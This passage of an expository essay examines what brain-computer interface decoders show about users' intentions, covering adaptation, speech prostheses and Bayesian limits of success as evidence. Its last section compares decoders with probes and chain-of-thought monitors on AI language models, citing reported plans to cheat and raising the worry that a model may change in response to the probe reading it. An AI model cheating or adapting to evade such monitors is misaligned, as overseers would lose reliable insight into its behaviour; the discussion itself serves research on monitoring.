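It seems most likely that the brain both changes its aim and adjusts single neurons, as the modellers also expect. The shared shifts and the planning signals suggest that re-aiming accounts for much of the learning in the first session. Local changes probably contribute too, especially over days. But the extra shift in rotated neurons is no longer sufficient evidence of local changes, because re-aiming with a few more variables can also produce it.

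What a decoder's output means depends on whether the brain adjusts single neurons or changes its aim. After re-aiming, the activity still means what it did before, but the new decoder labels it incorrectly. Someone could discover the mistake by running the original decoder on the same activity.

That check works only for intentions that the original calibration covered. In the clenched-fist example, the original decoder reads rates of 20 and 20 as no movement. That reading is correct about left and right, since the user intends neither, but it misses the clenched fist that is moving the cursor.

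If the neurons have changed, the original decoder may be the wrong one. Their activity would then mean something new, though perhaps only while the user controls the cursor. Monkey P used its neurons differently with its shuffled decoder, but they kept their usual tuning during real reaches. Someone who used the cursor's label to interpret the same neurons during a reach would misread them.

Automatic adaptation is harder to classify. A person whose motor plans had shifted without their noticing could honestly say they were trying to move right while their motor cortex showed the activity for a movement in another direction. The label "intends to move right" would correctly describe the person's goal but not the motor command, so a designer would have to specify which of the two the decoder should read.

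## Decoders that adapt along with their users

When a decoder stays fixed, any lasting improvement in control must come from the user. But in systems for people with paralysis, engineers often refit the decoder every day, and some systems adjust it during use, a practice called closed-loop decoder adaptation. This is partly because recordings drift. An electrode may shift slightly and pick up different cells, so the same intention produces different recorded firing rates from one day to the next.

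Refitting makes it hard to tell why control is good. Suppose a faulty decoder turns every movement 30° clockwise, and drift adds another d degrees. The user compensates by aiming a degrees counterclockwise, and refitting turns the decoder's output b degrees counterclockwise. The cursor is then off course by

error = 30 + d − a − b

The cursor goes straight whenever a + b = 30 + d, whether the user did all of the correcting or none of it. The experimenter can calculate b from the decoder's weights and see the error on the screen, but can use these to work out only the difference between a and d. A user who learned to correct by 10° without any drift looks the same as one who learned to correct by 15° while the recordings drifted by 5°.

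The two corrections can also interfere with each other. If there is no drift and the user and the decoder each correct the full 30° at the same time, the cursor ends up 30° off in the other direction. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* cites models in which joint adaptation becomes unstable because the user and the decoder learn at poorly matched rates.

### Training labels that always point at the target

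In *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016) divide closed-loop adaptation into three steps. The experimenter starts with an initial decoder, estimates the velocity the user intended while using it, and refits the decoder to those estimates. The second step relies on the designers' assumption about content, because nobody can measure the intended velocity.

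*A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design* (Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2012) introduced ReFIT, whose calibration assumes that users aim straight at the target. The experimenters first fitted an ordinary decoder while a monkey moved its arm or watched a moving cursor. The monkey then used this decoder to control the cursor while the system recorded its neural activity and the cursor's velocity. Before refitting the decoder, the experimenters rotated each recorded velocity to point at the target but kept its speed. If the cursor was moving up at 5 centimetres per second while the target lay to the right, the training label became 5 centimetres per second to the right. Whenever the cursor was on the target, they set the label to zero.

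Gilja and colleagues acknowledge that these labels were only a hypothesis about the monkeys' intentions. With the resulting decoder, two monkeys reached targets at least twice as fast as with a standard decoder, and 75 to 85% as fast as with their own arms. Some of this gain came from another change, which accounted for the effect of the cursor's position on neural activity.

The labels were used only in training, and the decoder had no information about the targets during use. One monkey could steer around barriers, succeeding in 75% of trials compared with 77% using its arm, although every movement label in training had pointed straight at a target. The straight-line assumption was apparently close enough to what the monkey was doing in training that the decoder also worked for curved paths.

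But the labels can be wrong in a way that refitting never reveals. For example, a user of the reversed two-neuron decoder, (r₂ − r₁)/10, may have learned to intend left in order to go right. When the target is on the right, the rates are 10 and 20, and the label is +1. When it is on the left, the rates are 20 and 10, and the label is −1. Refitting to these data gives (r₂ − r₁)/10 again, so the reversed decoder seems to have been correct.

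A second user has not adapted and still intends right. The rates are 20 and 10, and the cursor goes left at full speed. The experimenter rotates that velocity toward the target, which gives a label of +1, and refitting restores the original decoder, (r₁ − r₂)/10. Both users end up with perfect control and identical labels, but the labels match only the second user's intentions.

Shanechi and colleagues replaced the rotation rule with a model of an efficient user. Their model finds the commands that minimize the sum over time of

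|d − d*|² + w_v|v|² + w_r|u|²

where d is the cursor's position, d* is the target's position, v is the cursor's velocity and u is the user's command. The weights w_v and w_r set the importance of stopping and of saving effort. This gives an estimate of the intended speed, whereas the rotation rule keeps whatever speed the imperfect decoder produced. In experiments with one monkey, decoders trained this way performed better, which Shanechi and colleagues take as a sign that the model is closer to the monkey's real strategy. That is plausible, but the experimenter still supplies d*. The model would also label the user who intends left as intending right.

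Some experimenters help the user during training by mixing automatic movement toward the target into the decoder's output. With enough help, the cursor would reach the target even if the neural activity were random. Shanechi and colleagues warn that changing the level of assistance makes performance harder to interpret.

It is also unclear why training on presumed intentions works so well. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* notes that the mechanism is not fully understood, and it found a smaller benefit for monkeys' finger movements than earlier studies had found for arm movements. Researchers still use the method, as in *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control*, which applies it to the wrist and fingers.

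### Imitating natural activity or learning a new skill

Ganguly and Carmena found that refitting a decoder every day prevented a stable neural map from forming. In *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control*, Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014) investigated whether gentler adaptation could support learning, including when the recordings changed. They aimed for skill, meaning control and neural activity that stay stable over time and resist interference. The evidence in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* suggests that occasional adjustments produce signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder, even when the recordings gradually drift.

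This result bears on a long-running dispute about decoder design. Some researchers want decoders to imitate the natural relation between neural activity and movement as closely as possible. Others would rather keep a simple decoder fixed and let the brain learn to use it as a new skill.

The main argument for imitation is that users can start almost immediately. Another is that natural activity patterns can survive paralysis. In the woman whose finger movements Guan and colleagues decoded, the similarities between patterns resembled those in brain scans of able-bodied people. Gilja and colleagues add that refitting from random initial weights may get stuck at a mediocre solution, but this argument is weaker because Shanechi and colleagues' decoder converged regardless of its starting point.

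The argument for relying on the user's learning is that controlling a cursor differs from moving an arm, so even a decoder that perfectly copies the arm's code may not be the best one for a cursor. Users can correct the mismatch with practice, and a fixed decoder lets them build on the previous day's practice. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* treats control of these devices as a skill that researchers can study as it forms. This approach requires days of practice and stable recordings. In 2018, the review *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* noted that researchers had explored interfaces based on user adaptation only in preclinical studies.

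The two sides are closer than this suggests. Except for the shuffled decoder, Ganguly and Carmena's fixed decoders began as ordinary fits to arm movements. Gilja and colleagues favoured better algorithms, but expected that keeping the decoder consistent from day to day might improve performance further. In *Brain-computer interfaces*, Yuan, Shi and Wang (2026) argue that the brain and the decoder adapt to each other, so an interface neither reads minds nor merely fits curves. They also point out that a decoder can be useful without revealing the circuit that generated the activity.

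### A typist who became faster

A man with a spinal cord injury, known as T18, learned to type by attempting to move his fingers. Three movements per finger, 30 in total, covered a standard keyboard. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration took as few as 30 sentences. T18 reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. A second participant, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, reached 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia.

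In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026) analysed seven of T18's typing sessions, over which his average speed rose from 34 to 91 characters per minute. The team kept the decoder's design the same and recalibrated the decoder every day to compensate for drift. Its character error rate varied between 8 and 14% without a consistent trend. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that T18 had improved, not the decoder.

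The paths his neural activity followed through a low-dimensional space also became shorter as he typed faster, but their length was unrelated to the decoder's error rate. This fits the idea that he was learning, although shorter paths could be a result of typing faster instead of a cause.

T18 must have changed something himself, since a decoder cannot make a person attempt keystrokes more quickly. He set his own pace, so some of the gain may have come from growing confidence. Keeping the error rate near 10% while the speed nearly tripled may also have required a better decoder, because rapid keystrokes are probably harder to tell apart. The decoder did have more training data in each session.

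One of Hashimoto and colleagues' results suggests this. They trained a simple classifier separately on each session, and its accuracy declined over the days as the activity patterns for different keystrokes became more alike, but the decoder T18 was using did not get worse. A more direct test would be to have him type at his original speed with the later decoder. If he made fewer errors than at the start, the decoder would probably have improved too, although more precise finger attempts could also reduce errors.

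### Accurate speech on the first day

Speech decoders can work well before the user has had much chance to learn. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, worked with a man with ALS whose speech was unintelligible to most listeners. He had 256 electrodes in brain areas involved in speaking. On the first day, he spent 30 minutes attempting to say 213 sentences built from a 50-word vocabulary. After the team calibrated the decoder on these attempts, he used it with a word error rate of 0.44%. This figure excludes his first block of use, which the team paused because he cried with joy when the right words appeared.

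On the second day, the team expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words. After 260 more calibration sentences, which took 1.4 hours, the error rate was 9.8% (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 16.0%). By session 15 it had fallen to 2.5%. An earlier system in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* had an error rate of 23.8% with a vocabulary of the same size, after 16.8 hours of training data.

The 50-word test is much easier than the 125,000-word test. If all words were equally likely, identifying one would take 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50) instead of 16.9. Even so, the first-day result is the strongest case of control that came too early to be explained by the user's learning. The man produced all the calibration data before there was a decoder for him to adapt to, but Monkey P needed until the third day to master its shuffled decoder. The later improvement from 9.8% to 2.5% is harder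 to attribute to either the man or the decoder, because he was gaining practice while the decoder was gaining data and the team was improving its methods.

The decoder's mistakes also suggest that it was decoding attempted speech. It mostly confused phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) that people articulate in similar ways. It could also decode words that had not appeared in its training data.

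### How much the language model contributes

A speech decoder turns neural activity into a sentence in stages. Every 80 milliseconds, Card and colleagues' system estimated the probability of each English phoneme. A language model combined these estimates into words, using statistics about which words tend to occur together, and two more language models then selected the most likely sentence.

Suppose the neural evidence favours "pear" over "bear" by 3 to 2, but the language model makes "bear" nine times as likely as "pear" after the words "the grizzly". Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 2/3, or 6 to 1 in favour of "bear", which is usually the right answer. But if the man was joking about a grizzly pear, the system would replace what he said with something more ordinary.

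Card and colleagues therefore also measured phoneme errors before applying any language model. They attribute some of the improvement over the earlier system to a better language model, twice as many electrodes, and perhaps the man's slow speaking rate. Word accuracy measures the whole chain, so it overstates how precisely the neural activity alone identifies the words.

T18's typing gives a rough idea of how large the difference can be. About 10% of the characters from his neural decoder were wrong. If such errors fell at random, about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵) would contain at least one. Yet when he typed at his fastest, only 1.6% of the words in his finished text were wrong. The 10% and 1.6% figures may not come from the same sentences, but the language model probably corrected most of the errors.

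Language models also make the remaining mistakes harder for a listener to notice. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The sentence is fluent, but the man with ALS, now known as T15, rated it only "mostly correct".

### Two years of use at home

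The 2026 paper follows T15 through nearly two years and more than 3,800 hours of use at home. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. Conversation was harder. Of his 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as correct straight away and corrected another 12.9% himself.

Sentence length explains part of this difference, since his sentences averaged 10.7 words. For most of the study he also used an older decoder. He came to prefer silent speech, moving his face without making a sound, for which accuracy in the tests was 96.5%. At that accuracy, if errors were random, about 68% of sentences of average length would have no errors. The remaining gap suggests that repeating prompted sentences is an easier test than saying whatever one wants, though fatigue may also have contributed.

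In conversation there was no prompted text to use as training labels, so the system retrained itself on sentences that T15 had confirmed were correct. These labels are better evidence of what he meant than the assumption that he was aiming at a target, because he could reject them. But if he overlooked a plausible substitution by the language model, the wrong sentence would become training data. The team told him to be strict, even about the difference between "cat" and "cats", and he estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences. The researchers had no independent way to check.

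On day 600, Card and colleagues replaced T15's speech decoder with one of a different design and saw no temporary drop in performance, whereas Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys did worse when their familiar decoder changed. Card and colleagues suggest that speech decoding is closer to an open loop, since T15 can attempt a sentence without steering each word as he goes. The comparison with the monkeys is informal, and the new decoder had months of T15's data to train on, but it suggests that he had not tailored his neural activity closely to the old decoder.

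T15 did change his strategy in other ways. He switched from speaking aloud to silent speech because it was less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. The team had told him to control the cursor by attempting to move his right hand as if he were using a mouse. He said that over time he stopped thinking about moving and relied on "intuition". The cursor decoder's training labels still pointed from the cursor to the target. They may still have described his goal correctly, but they were no longer clearly connected to an attempted hand movement.

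T15's cursor decoder also combined fixed and adaptive parts. From day 654, the team used a neural network trained on up to 44 earlier calibration sessions. They did not refit it during the daily routine, which only updated the averages and spread of the incoming signals and trained the click detector. T15 gained control of the cursor in 0.8 minutes on average, compared with 2.0 minutes with the earlier decoder, which he calibrated each day.

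Silent speech still involves an attempt to speak. Inner speech, the words people say to themselves without trying to move their mouths, is a harder problem, partly because an experimenter can ask someone to imagine a sentence but cannot see whether they did. People also rehearse remarks they decide not to make and think of words they would never say to anyone. Even if a decoder identified these words correctly, displaying them could still be wrong.

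An inner-speech decoder can therefore be right that the user is thinking a word but wrong that the user wants to say it, and word accuracy tests only whether the user is thinking it. T15's system has some safeguards, since he can correct a sentence before having it read aloud and can turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving data. But the words appear on the screen while he is still attempting to say them. If the system decoded inner speech this way, correcting the sentence afterwards would be too late to keep a private thought from anyone who could see the screen.

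## What successful control does and does not show

When a person steers a cursor accurately with a decoder built to read intended movement, it is natural to conclude that the decoder really does read intended movement. The experiments with reversed and shuffled decoders suggest that accurate steering shows much less than this once the person has practised. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

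1. Users who see a decoder's output can learn to control it even if its assumed content is false.
2. After enough practice, they control it about as well as they would control a decoder whose assumed content is true.
3. A result that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives little support to either side.
4. Therefore, good control after practice gives little support to the decoder's assumed content.

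The assumed content may still be true, and a designer may have good evidence for it from calibration. The argument is only that a practised user's success adds little to that evidence.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule states how much a result should change one's confidence in a claim:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the calculation. The claim being tested is that the decoder's assumed content is true, and the last column gives the updated confidence of someone who started at 50%.

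| Result | Probability if content is true | Probability if content is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the first session | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| Failure in the first session | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 17% |
| Success after a week | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Failure after a week | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 33% |

On these numbers, success is strong evidence in the first session but almost no evidence after a week. A designer who was already 90% confident from the calibration data would be only 90.5% confident after seeing a practised user succeed.

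If a user fails in the first session and succeeds after a week, the early failure is the more useful result, and a designer who reports only the later success leaves it out. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the two results gives 0.22, which would lower confidence that the content is true from 50% to 18%. This assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the content is true, which is at best roughly right.

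The figure of 0.05 assumes that a false decoder is badly wrong, as a reversed or shuffled one is. But the error could be subtler, for example if the designers think the decoder reads intended velocity when the neurons actually track intended force, which is usually correlated with velocity. Success in the first session might then have a probability of 0.75 even though the content is false. The ratio would be 0.8/0.75, or 1.07, so immediate success would raise confidence only from 50% to 52%. This is a realistic worry, since Carmena and colleagues could predict hand position, hand velocity and gripping force from the same neurons.

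### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is easy to support if it means only that users can learn mappings that nobody fitted to their intentions. Monkeys have learned such mappings with single neurons and with a shuffled decoder, and Patel and colleagues showed that people can learn them with neurons outside the motor cortex. But the premise also requires the assumed content to be false while the user is succeeding, and individual-neuron learning can make that content true.

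The clearest case is the woman who sent the cursor up by attempting to move her wrist down. Monkey P's success with the shuffled decoder is less clear, because nobody knows what the monkey intended. In a 2017 commentary on Ganguly and Carmena's paper, Mikhail Lebedev points out that the monkeys may have been pressing on their arm restraints in different directions, since the paper mentions muscle recordings but presents no results that rule this out. That would weaken conclusions about how the neurons reorganized, but not the premise, because a decoder that supposedly reads shoulder and elbow angles would still be wrong about a monkey that was pushing against a restraint with its arm still.

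The second premise holds better for some measures than for others. Monkey P succeeded nearly as often with the shuffled decoder as with calibrated ones, and the woman did nearly as well under the reversed rule as under the ordinary one. Finer measures show larger differences. One monkey regained its full success rate with a changed decoder but took twice as long to reach each target, and Liu and Schieber's monkeys moved the cursor along much longer paths than with a joystick.

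Reporting speed and path length gives better evidence than reporting only success. But slow control doesn't show that the decoder's content is false, because noisy recordings also slow down users of correct decoders. To interpret the speed, a designer would need to compare it with the same person's speed on a decoder whose content is known to be true, and a designer who already had that decoder would have little need for the test.

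The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, but people often overlook it. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) describes a related mistake, the single-model-significance fallacy, which is to treat the fact that a model explains some of the data as evidence for that particular model. A significant linear correlation, for example, shows that two quantities are related but not that the relation is linear. Learning more requires comparing the model with others. Likewise, a designer who wants support for "intends to move right" should look for results that this description predicts better than its rivals do.

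### Slow learning and failed learning

Arbitrary decoders usually take longer to learn, so quick success is still evidence of true content. This is why the invented numbers for the first session and for a week later differ so much. But the evidence comes from the start of the learning curve, which can be very short. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, the brain can counteract a rotated decoder in tens to hundreds of trials. At five trials a minute, a monkey gets through fifty in ten minutes, so an average over the whole first session may already include a lot of learning.

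Learning speed can also mislead. With some new pairs of locations, one of Hwang and colleagues' monkeys succeeded immediately under the reversed rule, probably because it already knew a strategy that worked. Monkey P's performance levelled off by day 3 with its shuffled decoder but only after day 8 with a calibrated one. The comparison is unfair because the shuffled decoder read more neurons, but it suggests that a difference of a few days is weak evidence about content.

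This objection is partly right. Immediate success is good evidence that a decoder is not badly wrong, provided the user has no experience with similar decoders. The best example is the speech decoder that worked on its first day.

A second objection is that users fail to master some decoders, at least in the time experimenters give them. If most false decoders were impossible to learn, success would be strong evidence even after practice. Suppose, again with an invented number, that users can master only 40% of false decoders within a week. Success after a week then has a ratio of 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, and raises confidence from 50% to 70%. This is some evidence, but much weaker than success in the first session.

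However, the decoders that monkeys failed to learn within a session required patterns of activity that their neurons did not normally produce. A calibrated decoder, by contrast, is fitted to the user's natural activity, so natural patterns can control it whether or not its designers described them correctly. The objection therefore helps rule out scrambled decoders, but it does little to rule out a calibrated decoder whose designers misdescribed the activity, which is the more likely mistake in practice.

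### Re-aiming and real intentions

Re-aiming works only because the neurons already carry information about something the user can intend. One could therefore argue that successful re-aiming confirms that the decoder reads intentions, even if it gets the direction wrong.

This is partly right. The woman could solve the reversed rule only because her neurons fired differently when she attempted to move up than when she attempted to move down, and she failed when no attempted direction satisfied the rule. Her success was therefore evidence that the neurons' activity depended on some intention. But a decoder's assumed content is a particular intention, and her success gave no reason to prefer "up" to "down" as that content.

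A user can also control a decoder without intending a movement. Hwang and colleagues cite experiments on the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain involved in directing attention. When a monkey deliberately raised the activity of a neuron there, its attention shifted to the part of the visual field that the neuron responded to. A designer who assumed that the neuron reflected a planned reach could have built a decoder that the monkey controlled well by shifting its attention.

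### Usefulness without meaning

Someone who needs a prosthesis may reasonably not care what the neurons stand for. Arrow keys work well, even though pressing one hardly resembles the movement it causes on the screen. In *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an interface modeled on such keys, and the monkeys learned to use it from feedback.

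A prosthesis can be useful even if its output does not accurately describe the user's mental state, so we should not require accuracy from every prosthesis. But its usefulness is not a reason to believe that the output is accurate. This matters when someone uses the output for anything other than letting the user control the device, such as inferring what a person wants when they are not trying to control anything, or deciding whether they meant to say a word they were thinking.

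True content can also make a decoder more useful, because the decoder may still work in situations it was not trained on. Gilja and colleagues' monkey could steer around barriers with a decoder trained on straight paths, and Card and colleagues' system could decode words absent from its training data. A user might eventually learn to do similar things with an arbitrary decoder, but would probably need more practice.

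### What success does show

The user of a linear decoder, y = D r + c, can reach targets more often than chance only by changing the firing rates r in ways that change D r and depend on where the target is. Success therefore shows that the user can vary the combinations of firing rates that affect the decoder's output, and can link this variation to a goal. With the two-neuron decoder (r₁ − r₂)/10, for example, success shows that the user can control the difference between the two rates, but it shows nothing about their sum.

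Even this limited conclusion assumes that the success did not come from automatic assistance or a language model.

The ability to link neural activity to a goal is still interesting, partly because it extends far beyond the motor system. In *The sensory representation of causally controlled objects*, Clancy and Mrsic-Flogel (2021) trained mice to guide a cursor with the activity of arbitrary pairs of cortical regions. As long as they had sensory feedback, the mice could quickly change how the two regions' activity was related in order to control the cursor, even when that activity was normally correlated.

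Neurons in the higher visual cortex also responded more strongly to the cursor when a mouse controlled it than when the mouse only watched it, and most strongly as the cursor approached the target. This is evidence that the mice's brains processed the cursor differently when the mice controlled it. But the experimenters could have chosen other pairs of regions, so the mice's success does not show that the chosen pair was normally involved in moving objects.

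*Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* describes control of an interface as essentially the same process as operant conditioning. On this view, neural activity comes to have a consequence that the animal wants but that the experimenter chose.

It may seem that one could learn more by measuring the neurons' tuning during control. If a neuron fires most when the cursor moves right, it is tempting to conclude that it stands for "right". In his commentary, Lebedev explains why this reasoning is largely circular. Suppose a decoder sets the cursor's position by

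x = aN + contributions from other neurons

y = bN + contributions from other neurons

where N is one neuron's firing rate. If the other neurons' rates are unrelated to N, the neuron's preferred direction will be (a, b), even if its firing is meaningless noise. A neuron with weights (1, 0) will seem to prefer right simply because its spikes push the cursor to the right.

Correlations between neurons can also change a neuron's apparent tuning. Suppose a second neuron has weights (0, 1), so that it pushes the cursor up, and its rate rises and falls exactly in step with the first neuron's. Whenever the first neuron fires more, the cursor now moves both right and up, so its preferred direction appears to shift by 45° to the upper right only because the two neurons have become correlated. Lebedev therefore recommends that experimenters compare tuning during control with the tuning the decoder imposes.

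### Information a decoder can find and information the brain uses

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity without connecting it to any device face a related problem. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum holds that if a decoder can extract information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, whereas a successful decoder shows only that the information is there.

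Their main example is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A decoder can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from voxels in the primary visual cortex. Neurons there represent tilt, but they are grouped in columns about 2 millimetres across, smaller than a typical voxel. The decoder may be using uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. So even in a region known to represent tilt, a decoder may be reading tilt from something the brain does not use for that purpose.

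High decoding accuracy does not show that a brain region is specialized for what is decoded. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study that decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from an area specialized for motion. Low accuracy can also mislead, as when fMRI decoders in monkeys failed to identify individual faces from regions whose single neurons strongly represent them.

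A decoder can succeed even when it is based on the wrong kind of code. The simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* stored numbers in binary and described them by their decimal features, and decoding still worked. Seven, for example, is 111 in binary. Each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number, so a decoder can learn to translate between them, and its success doesn't show which system the brain uses.

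Kriegeskorte and Douglas also distinguish between information that is present and information that other brain regions use, but they argue that if a weighted sum of firing rates gives the answer, a neuron that received enough of the same inputs could compute it too. Ritchie and colleagues deny that linear decoding shows even this much, because linear decoders are so good at finding any difference between two conditions.

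Whether a decoder's success shows that a neuron could read the same information probably depends on the recording. No neuron receives a voxel as input, so successful decoding from voxels is weak evidence of what a neuron could read. The inference is more plausible with recorded spikes, although the next neuron may not be connected to the cells the experimenter recorded.

In a brain-computer interface, neurons' activity moves the cursor because the experimenter has connected the two. Golub and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to attribute the cursor's movements to particular neurons. But the connection is artificial, so it doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses the same activity to plan or produce the movement named in the decoder's description. Ritchie and colleagues note that interface research generally doesn't infer neural function from decoding, and they think cognitive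 neuroscience is usually in no better position to infer it.

Linking a decoder to behaviour helps show that the brain uses the decoded information, but it is not always enough. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged shapes in a scanner. Two visual regions contained information about the shape's category, but only one contained information that a decoder could find on correct trials and not on incorrect ones. This suggests that only that region's information guided the answers. But a region's activity may predict behaviour only because it is correlated with activity elsewhere that the brain uses.

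Ritchie and colleagues would prefer to derive a prediction from a psychological theory. For example, people should be slower to classify an object when the activity pattern it evokes lies close to the boundary between a decoder's categories, because such cases should be harder to decide. Two studies confirmed this prediction. Ritchie and colleagues regard such results as promising but insufficient to establish what the activity represents.

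### Tests that bear on content

Several tests can provide evidence that final performance does not, but each has its own weaknesses.

| Test | What it can tell apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-block performance | A roughly correct decoder and a badly wrong one | Experienced users may adapt at once, and subtly wrong decoders also do well |
| Prediction on held-out open-loop data | A relation that existed without feedback and one the user learned through feedback | Related variables predict equally well, and the relation may change during control |
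| Untrained neurons | A shared change of aim and a change limited to the trained neurons | Correlated neurons can shift together without a change of aim |
| After-effects | A change in the user's commands and corrections made during each movement | A user who can switch strategies at will may show none |
| Verbal report | Different deliberate strategies that move the cursor in the same way | People may not notice automatic adaptation, and animals cannot report |
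| Transfer to new tasks | Content that holds generally and a link learned for one task | A learned strategy may transfer too |
| Causal intervention | Activity the brain uses and activity that only accompanies what it uses | Artificial stimulation may not reproduce the natural activity |

A test on held-out open-loop data would have exposed the shuffled decoder, which could not reliably predict the monkey's arm movements in recordings. The test is worth repeating after practice. The designer could hide the cursor, ask the user to attempt each movement, and run the decoder on the resulting activity. If the user had mastered a reversed rule, the decoder would output "down" when they attempted an upward movement, revealing the mistake.

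How much a test shows also depends on whether it goes beyond the conditions used to train the decoder. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a decoder trained to tell pictures of cats and dogs apart. If the test uses new recordings of responses to the same pictures, the decoder should work even with activity from the retina, which does not sort animals into categories. Only a test with new cats and dogs can show that the activity separates the two categories. By the same reasoning, a decoder of intended direction should also work for directions and speeds that were not part of calibration.

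The relation found in an open loop sometimes holds when the user gains control. In *Preservation of Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Zhang, Aflalo and colleagues (2020) studied a paralysed woman, probably the same one who learned the reversed wrist rule. She imagined or attempted squeezing her left or right hand while a cursor moved up and down by itself. She then controlled the cursor, which rose when she imagined or attempted a squeeze and fell when she relaxed. Her neural activity differed between the four kinds of squeeze in largely the same way in both conditions.

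This makes it more reasonable to apply open-loop findings to closed-loop control in that brain area, although earlier studies of the motor cortex found substantial changes in tuning. The labels still depended on her following instructions, because nobody else could check whether she was imagining a squeeze or attempting one.

Behaviour sometimes reveals that the training labels were wrong. *Beyond the brain-computer interface* (Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2022) describes a decoder of where monkeys were directing their attention. Its designers trained it on correct trials, assuming that the monkey had attended exactly to the cued location in each one. On new trials, the decoder often placed the monkey's attention some distance from the cued location, even when the monkey responded correctly.

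These differences predicted behaviour, which suggests they were not just decoding errors. The closer the decoded location was to the cue when the target appeared, the less likely the monkey was to miss the target. When the researchers retrained the decoder only on correct trials in which attention seemed to have been closest to the cue, its output predicted success considerably better. This is good evidence that the first labels were inaccurate, but weaker evidence that the brain uses the decoded activity to direct attention, because activity that is only correlated with attention could also predict misses.

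After-effects are less informative about content. When Ferrea and colleagues removed their 30° rotation, the cursor's path at first curved in the opposite direction, which shows that the monkeys had changed their commands and were not just correcting each movement as they saw it go wrong. But the absence of an after-effect would not show that a user had never changed strategy, since the woman with the reversed wrist rule could switch between the two rules when the experimenters mixed them.

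Transfer tests check whether what a decoder is said to read out also has effects outside the task. If activity in the frontal eye field reflects attention, a monkey that raises this activity should also get better at noticing things in the corresponding place, and the experiments that Hwang and colleagues cite found that the monkey's attention did shift there. For a decoder of intended movement, an equivalent test might check whether the output also predicts which of two objects the user will choose to reach for without a cursor.

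Causal intervention is the most direct test of whether the brain uses the activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend it and cite an experiment in which electrically stimulating the inferotemporal cortex, a visual region, influenced how faces were categorized. To test a decoder of intended movement, the experimenter would first have to disconnect it from the cursor. Otherwise, evoking the pattern for "right" would move the cursor right whatever the pattern represented. The experimenter could then check whether the user felt an urge to move right when stimulated, or chose targets on the right more often. Either result would be much better evidence that the pattern represents an intention to move right than accurate cursor control is. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because the stimulation might have failed to reproduce the natural pattern.

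## How far the comparison with probes on AI models holds

Researchers who monitor AI models use a tool that closely resembles a BCI decoder. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these activations, such as whether the model is being deceptive. The simplest kind is linear, and Bau Lab's *Tutorial* writes it as

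ŷ = W h + b

where h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights, b is an offset and ŷ is the predicted property. This is the same formula as the linear decoder, y = D r + c, with activations in place of firing rates.

Fitting a probe also resembles calibration. Researchers run the model on texts they have labelled, for example as honest or deceptive, and record its activations. They then find the W and b that best predict the labels, without changing the model. A probe used as a safeguard raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold. It takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) that leading AI companies already use such probes.

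A monitor is any automated check on a model's activations, written reasoning or actions. Many models generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer, and a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, OpenAI reported that this reasoning often contains explicit plans to cheat, with phrases like "Let's hack".

If a probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Bau Lab warns that the model may still not use that information. Ritchie and colleagues make the same objection to arguments from brain decoding. The experiments with arbitrary decoders raise a different concern, that a network may change in response to the decoder that reads it.

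### Matching the parts

| Brain-computer interface | AI model with a probe |
|---|---|
| Recorded firing rates | Activations |
| Decoder | Probe |
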